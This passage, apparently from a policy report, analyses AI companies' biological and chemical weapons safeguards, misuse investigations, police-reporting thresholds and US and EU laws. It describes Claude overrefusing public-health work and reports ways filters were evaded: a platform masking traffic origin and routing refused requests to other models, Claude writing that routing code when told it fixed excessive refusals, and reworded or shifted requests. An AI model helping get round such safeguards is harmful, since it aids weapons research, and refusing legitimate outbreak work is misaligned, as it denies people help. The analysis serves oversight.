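OpenAI has since divided the programme into two tiers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday tasks like reviewing literature and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. Rosalind Research requires a further review and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Customers in both tiers may use the models only for internal work and can't share access with outsiders.

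Anthropic's counterpart, the Life Sciences Verification Program, covers its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

#### Who is left out

These conditions favour large institutions. OpenAI's launch customers included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher, which already employ people to manage compliance and security. A company with three employees may have nobody it can name to watch for insider threats, and an independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, has also raised the problem of defining legitimate research.

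OpenAI has partly addressed these problems. Laboratories at US universities can apply for a separate academic plan, and OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind to researchers, public health teams and mission-driven organisations working on defence against disease. These offers reduce the cost and the bias towards companies, but they do less for laboratories outside the United States. A laboratory in Nairobi, for example, is not eligible for the academic plan and would need a business agreement. Even in the United States, the doctoral student with the slow-growing vaccine virus could not sign up herself. The head of her laboratory would have to apply, and approval would not cover the rest of the university.

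#### Accounts worth stealing

An approved account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, especially if no filter blocks answers in real time. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the safety of trusted access would depend partly on its customers' security, but considered the risk minimal because it vets them. It now requires customers to restrict access to people who need it. Under the terms for its ordinary models, they must also report any suspected intrusion within 24 hours.

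The 24 hours begin only when the customer suspects something. In a hacking case from Anthropic's 2026 threat report, a criminal used one stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks. In that time, a thief could ask an unfiltered biology model a great many questions. OpenAI's monitoring might detect that the questions no longer matched the customer's research, but a thief interested in a similar subject would be harder to spot. The objection is a good argument for strict security at approved laboratories, but not for abolishing trusted access, because the alternatives are to block the vaccine researcher as well or to unblock everybody.

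### From a flag to a ban

A single flagged question rarely leads to a ban. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company removes users who consistently try to break through Claude's safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's reviewers included experts in biological threats.

Repeatedly rewording a refused question is better evidence of bad intent than a single alarming word, because few students would do it dozens of times. But a scientist has good reason to reword a legitimate question that a filter keeps refusing, so a filter that blocks too much makes innocent people look more suspicious to reviewers.

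In OpenAI's two-day trial, every active red teamer landed in the review queue and lost their account. The testers' requests justified all of these bans, even though none of the testers intended harm. OpenAI was right to ban people based on their requests, since reviewers who waited for proof of intent would hardly ever act, but a ban of this kind is very weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

Vetted customers get gentler treatment than ordinary users. If a GPT-Rosalind customer's work looks suspicious, OpenAI may ask for an explanation, demand better security or limit the customer's access before revoking it. Ordinary users can appeal, but usually only after losing their accounts. The difference is partly justified because OpenAI knows who its GPT-Rosalind customers are and what they are supposed to be researching. Reviewers could still ask ordinary users for an explanation in borderline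 cases, even if many explanations would be hard to check.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, is the most detailed account so far of real users under suspicion. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence from its own platform before. Anthropic left out the countries, the institutions and many of the technical details.

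| Case | Research | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering the chikungunya virus, including how it spreads and evades immunity | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off all but Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | Allowed it |
| 4 | Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Let most of it through |
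| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through |

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. That combination prompted an investigation, which led to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

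Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the chikungunya project that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain. It had also written much of the code that diverted biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The research continued even though the filter worked as Anthropic had designed it to.

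In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters on the stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models gave limited help, mainly with analysing data, planning studies and writing. This is the best evidence in the report that filters can reduce the help a skilled person gets, although nobody outside the company can check its estimate.

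The third case concerned one customer of a reseller that passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen customers in a few days. The customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed the application because it proposed removing a gene to weaken a virus. But a researcher who knows which gene weakens a virus when removed also knows which one to preserve or strengthen.

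The researcher in the fourth case was looking for painkillers and antidepressants in animal venoms, but the same software could have produced paralysing substances. The researcher in the fifth case described mostly medical goals and told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The filters let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop experts from studying new molecules.

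#### Why the purpose remained unclear

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. All five projects could have led to a better vaccine, drug or warning system, and a capable attacker would describe a project that way too. The scientists may not have known the purpose of their work. Anthropic compares them to the thousands of people who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

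The circumstantial evidence is weaker than it first appears. In all five cases, users hid their location or tried in other ways to get round Anthropic's regional limits, but anyone using Claude from an unsupported country has to do that, including people who only want help with homework. Someone might use vague names in a progress report to conceal a weapon or to protect an unpublished discovery. The link to a military institute is more worrying, although armies also develop vaccines.

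Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity connected with institutions in states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so an institution's name is not enough to identify a weapons researcher.

In the two toxin cases, Anthropic therefore banned the users for using Claude from an unsupported region, which it could prove. This was practical, but a researcher in a supported country could have done the same work without breaking that rule, and Anthropic would then have had to decide whether the work's purpose broke the ban on weapons.

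Anthropic concludes that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. The five cases support this up to a point, since a reviewer who knows the institution and the project can judge a request better than a filter. But vetting would not have solved the Biopreparat problem, because many of its scientists could have given honest and reassuring answers about their work. Reviewers would also have to find out who pays for the research and who will use the results.

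### When should a company tell the police?

A ban removes one person from one company's products. Only the police or another public authority can search a home, trace a purchase or find out whether somebody has already started building a weapon. Except where the law requires them to report, companies have mostly decided for themselves when to contact the authorities.

In its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it might notify law enforcement in "extreme cases". Anthropic says it would report people who openly state an intention to cause harm, and that it shares information about its investigations with authorities where appropriate. Neither company specifies how likely or imminent an attack must be before it contacts the authorities.

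OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content, but had not told the police because it saw no credible or imminent plan. OpenAI told the Canadian government that, under the new criteria, a user need not have discussed a target, a method and a time to be reported. It said that it would have reported the attacker's account under these criteria.

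The change came too late to affect some of the people in The Wall Street Journal's account, whom OpenAI had already suspended but not reported. It is also unclear how the new criteria apply to someone who asks for a recipe but never mentions wanting to hurt anyone.

#### The case for reporting earlier

Someone who loses a ChatGPT account can open another chatbot the same evening, and the platform in Anthropic's first case returned within days. The company that issued the ban may never learn what the person does next. The police may already have a complaint from a former partner or a report of a suspicious purchase, and a flagged conversation could connect such reports.

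Speed matters most with poisons, because one answer may be enough to help someone cause harm. A company that waits for evidence of a credible and imminent danger before acting may never see it, since people don't have to tell a chatbot their plans.

In a related argument about governments, Anthropic says that AI companies can now see research that inspectors and intelligence agencies would otherwise miss, and that learning of it early leaves time for diplomacy or, in the most extreme cases, an arrest.

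#### The case against

If companies report users earlier, they will report more people who have done nothing wrong. A crime writer, a worried parent and a toxicology student may all ask how much of a substance is fatal. If a company suspends them by mistake, they lose a useful product, but if it reports them, they may face a search, questions at work or trouble at a border. A police record of the suspicion may also outlast the investigation.

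Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and institutions because identifying them could expose them to harm. A confidential report to the authorities carries less risk than publication, but the risk could still be serious for a scientist in an authoritarian state or a foreign researcher who needs a visa.

Users lose privacy even if the company never reports them. People tell chatbots about illnesses, quarrels and unpublished work, and in the toxin case Anthropic's investigators learned about a national research programme from progress reports that a scientist was writing with Claude. Users who expect the police to read such conversations may stop asking questions, even when they need to know whether something they swallowed is dangerous. Determined attackers could avoid the monitoring by switching to an open-weight model.

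#### How sure a company should be

Much of this disagreement comes down to how certain a company must be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is planning an attack, *H* the harm that a report would prevent on average if they are, and *C* the harm it would do if they are not. Reporting does more good than harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

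If *H* is 1,000 times as large as *C*, the company should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of planning an attack, even though almost everyone at that threshold would be innocent. If *H* is only ten times as large, the threshold rises to about 9%. This is a reason to report a suspected plan for a pandemic on weaker evidence than a suspected plan for a single poisoning.

The formula makes early reporting look better than it is because it treats each report separately. A police unit that receives a thousand weak reports a week can't investigate them properly and may overlook a serious one, which lowers *H* for every report. *H* is also small if the user lives in a country whose police would not act, or whose government is paying for the work.

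A question about a dangerous substance should not be enough for a company to report a user to the police. A stated wish to hurt someone should be, and so should a question combined with a concrete step such as trying to buy the ingredients. In less clear cases, a trained reviewer has to weigh the whole conversation, and the company could ask the user for an explanation or consult an outside specialist without naming the user. Companies could also publish how many users they report each year and how many of the reports turn out to be justified, as far as the police will tell them. Without those numbers, people who think the thresholds are too high or too low cannot show that they are right.

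## Does any law require companies to keep these bans?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York requires companies to include a CBRN ban in their usage policies. EU law comes closest to requiring safeguards, because it obliges makers of the most capable models to reduce the risks those models create. California requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027.

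A law can require a company to have safeguards, to tell the public or a regulator about them, or to report incidents and dangerous users. A company can meet one of these duties while neglecting another. The table shows the status of each duty in December 2026.

| Rule | Must have safeguards | Must disclose them | Must report incidents | In force from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, against systemic risks | To the regulator | Yes | 2 August 2025 (fines a year later) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
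| California, SB 53 | Those in the company's own plan | To the public and the state | Within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Those in the company's own plan | To the public and the state | Within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| US executive order 14409 | No | Only if the company volunteers | No | 2 June 2026 | None |

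### The European Union

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations to have. Providers must assess and mitigate such risks, which include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains. A provider could use a filter to do this, but could also try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data.

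A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined 3% of that, or €300 million. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on this chapter to comply with the Act, but the chapter's chairs call the code voluntary in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that doesn't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

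Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks, including CBRN, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until it is acceptable. The assessment must cover radiological and nuclear weapons, for which OpenAI's 2026 system cards have no category. But each company makes the initial judgement of what is acceptable, and the code sets no minimum recall for a filter.

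Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. According to BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must also report serious incidents, for example within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. A chatbot answer that nobody acts on would not normally count as a serious incident.

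These duties may become lighter. Stanciuc wrote in September 2026 that the EU had just agreed to cut back rules of this kind (*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

### California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

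A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new model, it must also publish its risk assessments and any general restrictions on use, which it can do in a system card. A company therefore has to disclose a ban on CBRN weapons only if it has one.

The company largely decides what to promise in its framework. The state can fine a company that promises a biology filter and leaves it off, but it has little to enforce under this rule if the company never promised one. The company can also withdraw a promise as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

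The law treats chatbot answers about weapons as a catastrophic risk only if the model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. There must also be a foreseeable risk that this assistance will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a "substantially similar form" doesn't count.

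This exception gives legal force to the companies' usual defence that a library would have provided the same facts. It clearly covers a chatbot that repeats a textbook paragraph, but it may not cover one that turns facts from 50 papers into a guide, because a court could reasonably decide that the guide is not similar in form to the scattered facts.

A developer that discovers harm from a catastrophic risk must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. None of the forbidden answers that journalists obtained in 2025 and 2026 is known to have caused harm on that scale, so this rule would not have required a report.

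Anthropic's feedback platforms had no biology filters for eleven months, the last three of them after SB 53 took effect, but the law may not have covered this lapse either. Under the law, a company does not "deploy" a model by giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, and Anthropic's contractors were doing roughly that kind of work. The company could still have broken the law if its framework had promised filters on those platforms.

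Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For any company large enough to be subject to it, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine for one violation would be $100,000, which may be less than a good filter costs to run. Bad publicity could cost the company far more. Smaller developers of frontier models have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

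SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. That protection does not extend to reports made to journalists, although employees were among The Wall Street Journal's sources. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, so the law may not make them release the test results they now withhold. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

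### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's size thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk.

New York will be stricter about disclosure. Developers must describe their safeguards "in detail" and report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to register. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so the state could ask for filter scores without another law. The act does not give people harmed by an AI product a new right to sue.

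In both states, these duties apply to the company that trained the model. The developer of a homework app that runs on another company's model has none of these duties, even if only that developer can see which student is asking about nerve agents.

### The federal order and the bills in Congress

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining new models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the framework to a Biden-era requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

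The order does little for safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it never mentions them and agencies select the models it covers by their cyber abilities. A model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking would not qualify. Government testers can still examine models' biology abilities under separate agreements, as they did with ChatGPT agent in 2025.

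Several proposals in Congress would go further:

- A House bill of 25 June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
- A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) has the details).
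- The FRONTIER Act would require leading AI companies to have independent evaluators assess their models' safety. OpenAI supports that provision, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain* (2026), along with three bills on biological data and research.
- A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
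- A House Democrat's draft from October would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

None of these appears to have become law by early December. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so it could reduce protection overall if Congress kept that part and weakened the rest.

### No general duty to report a user

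US law does not directly require AI companies to tell the authorities about users who ask how to make biological weapons or poisons, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). The article describes a case reported by The Wall Street Journal in which a user got detailed instructions for making ricin and then said they wanted to kill their parents.

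Even SB 53's 24-hour rule would not cover that conversation. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a plan to kill two people is far below the law's threshold of more than 50 people. So whether the police hear about such a user depends mostly on the company's own reporting criteria. In May 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats.

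### What older laws add

Criminal law applies to the user. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997, which Meta cites in its Llama 4 policy, made it a federal crime to develop or possess biological or chemical weapons, whether or not a chatbot helped. Another federal law forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that they intend to use it for a violent crime. A company whose chatbot has millions of users will rarely know what a user intends. Its legal position would be weaker if a reviewer had read an explicit threat and left the account open.

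Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which could include advertising a filter that the company knows it has switched off. But a vague claim such as "strong safeguards" is hard to disprove, and a company that makes no claims about its safeguards hasn't deceived anyone. SB 53 adds a more specific ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

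No authority is publicly known to have applied either kind of law to a CBRN filter. In the Gujarat ricin case, the police arrested the user.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who gets a forbidden answer about a virus may still need to buy synthetic DNA, which specialised manufacturers make to order. A manufacturer that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order the sequence. Screening works even if the customer got the instructions from an open-weight model with no filter.

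In the United States, many large manufacturers screen voluntarily. A White House framework from 2024 would have required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025. Neither step obliged manufacturers to screen orders from private customers. Because screening is voluntary, an attacker can look for a seller that doesn't do it.

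California may close part of this gap. In September, OpenAI backed four of the state's bills, including one on screening for biological threats. Stanciuc reports that Newsom had already signed two of the four, but it is unclear whether the screening bill was one of them.

DNA screening does nothing against most chemical poisons or radioactive material. A customer could also ask a chatbot for help getting past it, the kind of request SecureBio tested on GPT-6.2 Astra. But a mandatory check on purchases would still be worth having, because it doesn't depend on every AI company's filter working.

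### Binding standards or free choice of methods

The best argument for binding standards is that the people a company fails to protect are mostly not its customers. Users complain or leave when a filter blocks too much, so the company suffers much of the harm itself, but strangers may die when it blocks too little. Competition therefore pushes companies towards weaker filters, and a company that wants to be careful has to worry about less careful rivals. OpenAI now asks Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, although Stanciuc warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

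The White House said that overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Stricter filters can also obstruct public health work. Digi.no reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using Claude to trace a cruise ship outbreak because Claude refused questions containing the word "pathogen".

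Prescribing a method would also be risky because the technology changes quickly. If a law in early 2025 had required separate input and output classifiers, Anthropic might have had to keep them after finding a design that needed far less computing. If the law instead set a minimum recall, the share of harmful content a filter must catch, companies could reach it by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

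These are good arguments against writing a filter's design into law, but they don't justify relying on companies to test their own filters. A regulator could let each company choose its methods but have independent evaluators test the released product with unpublished prompts. The company would have to publish how many forbidden requests got through, how many harmless ones it blocked and which of its products lack the filter. Such tests are expensive, so lawmakers should limit them to models capable enough to give dangerous help. For those models, lawmakers should also set a maximum failure rate for the most dangerous requests. Otherwise a company could publish a bad score and keep selling the product unchanged.
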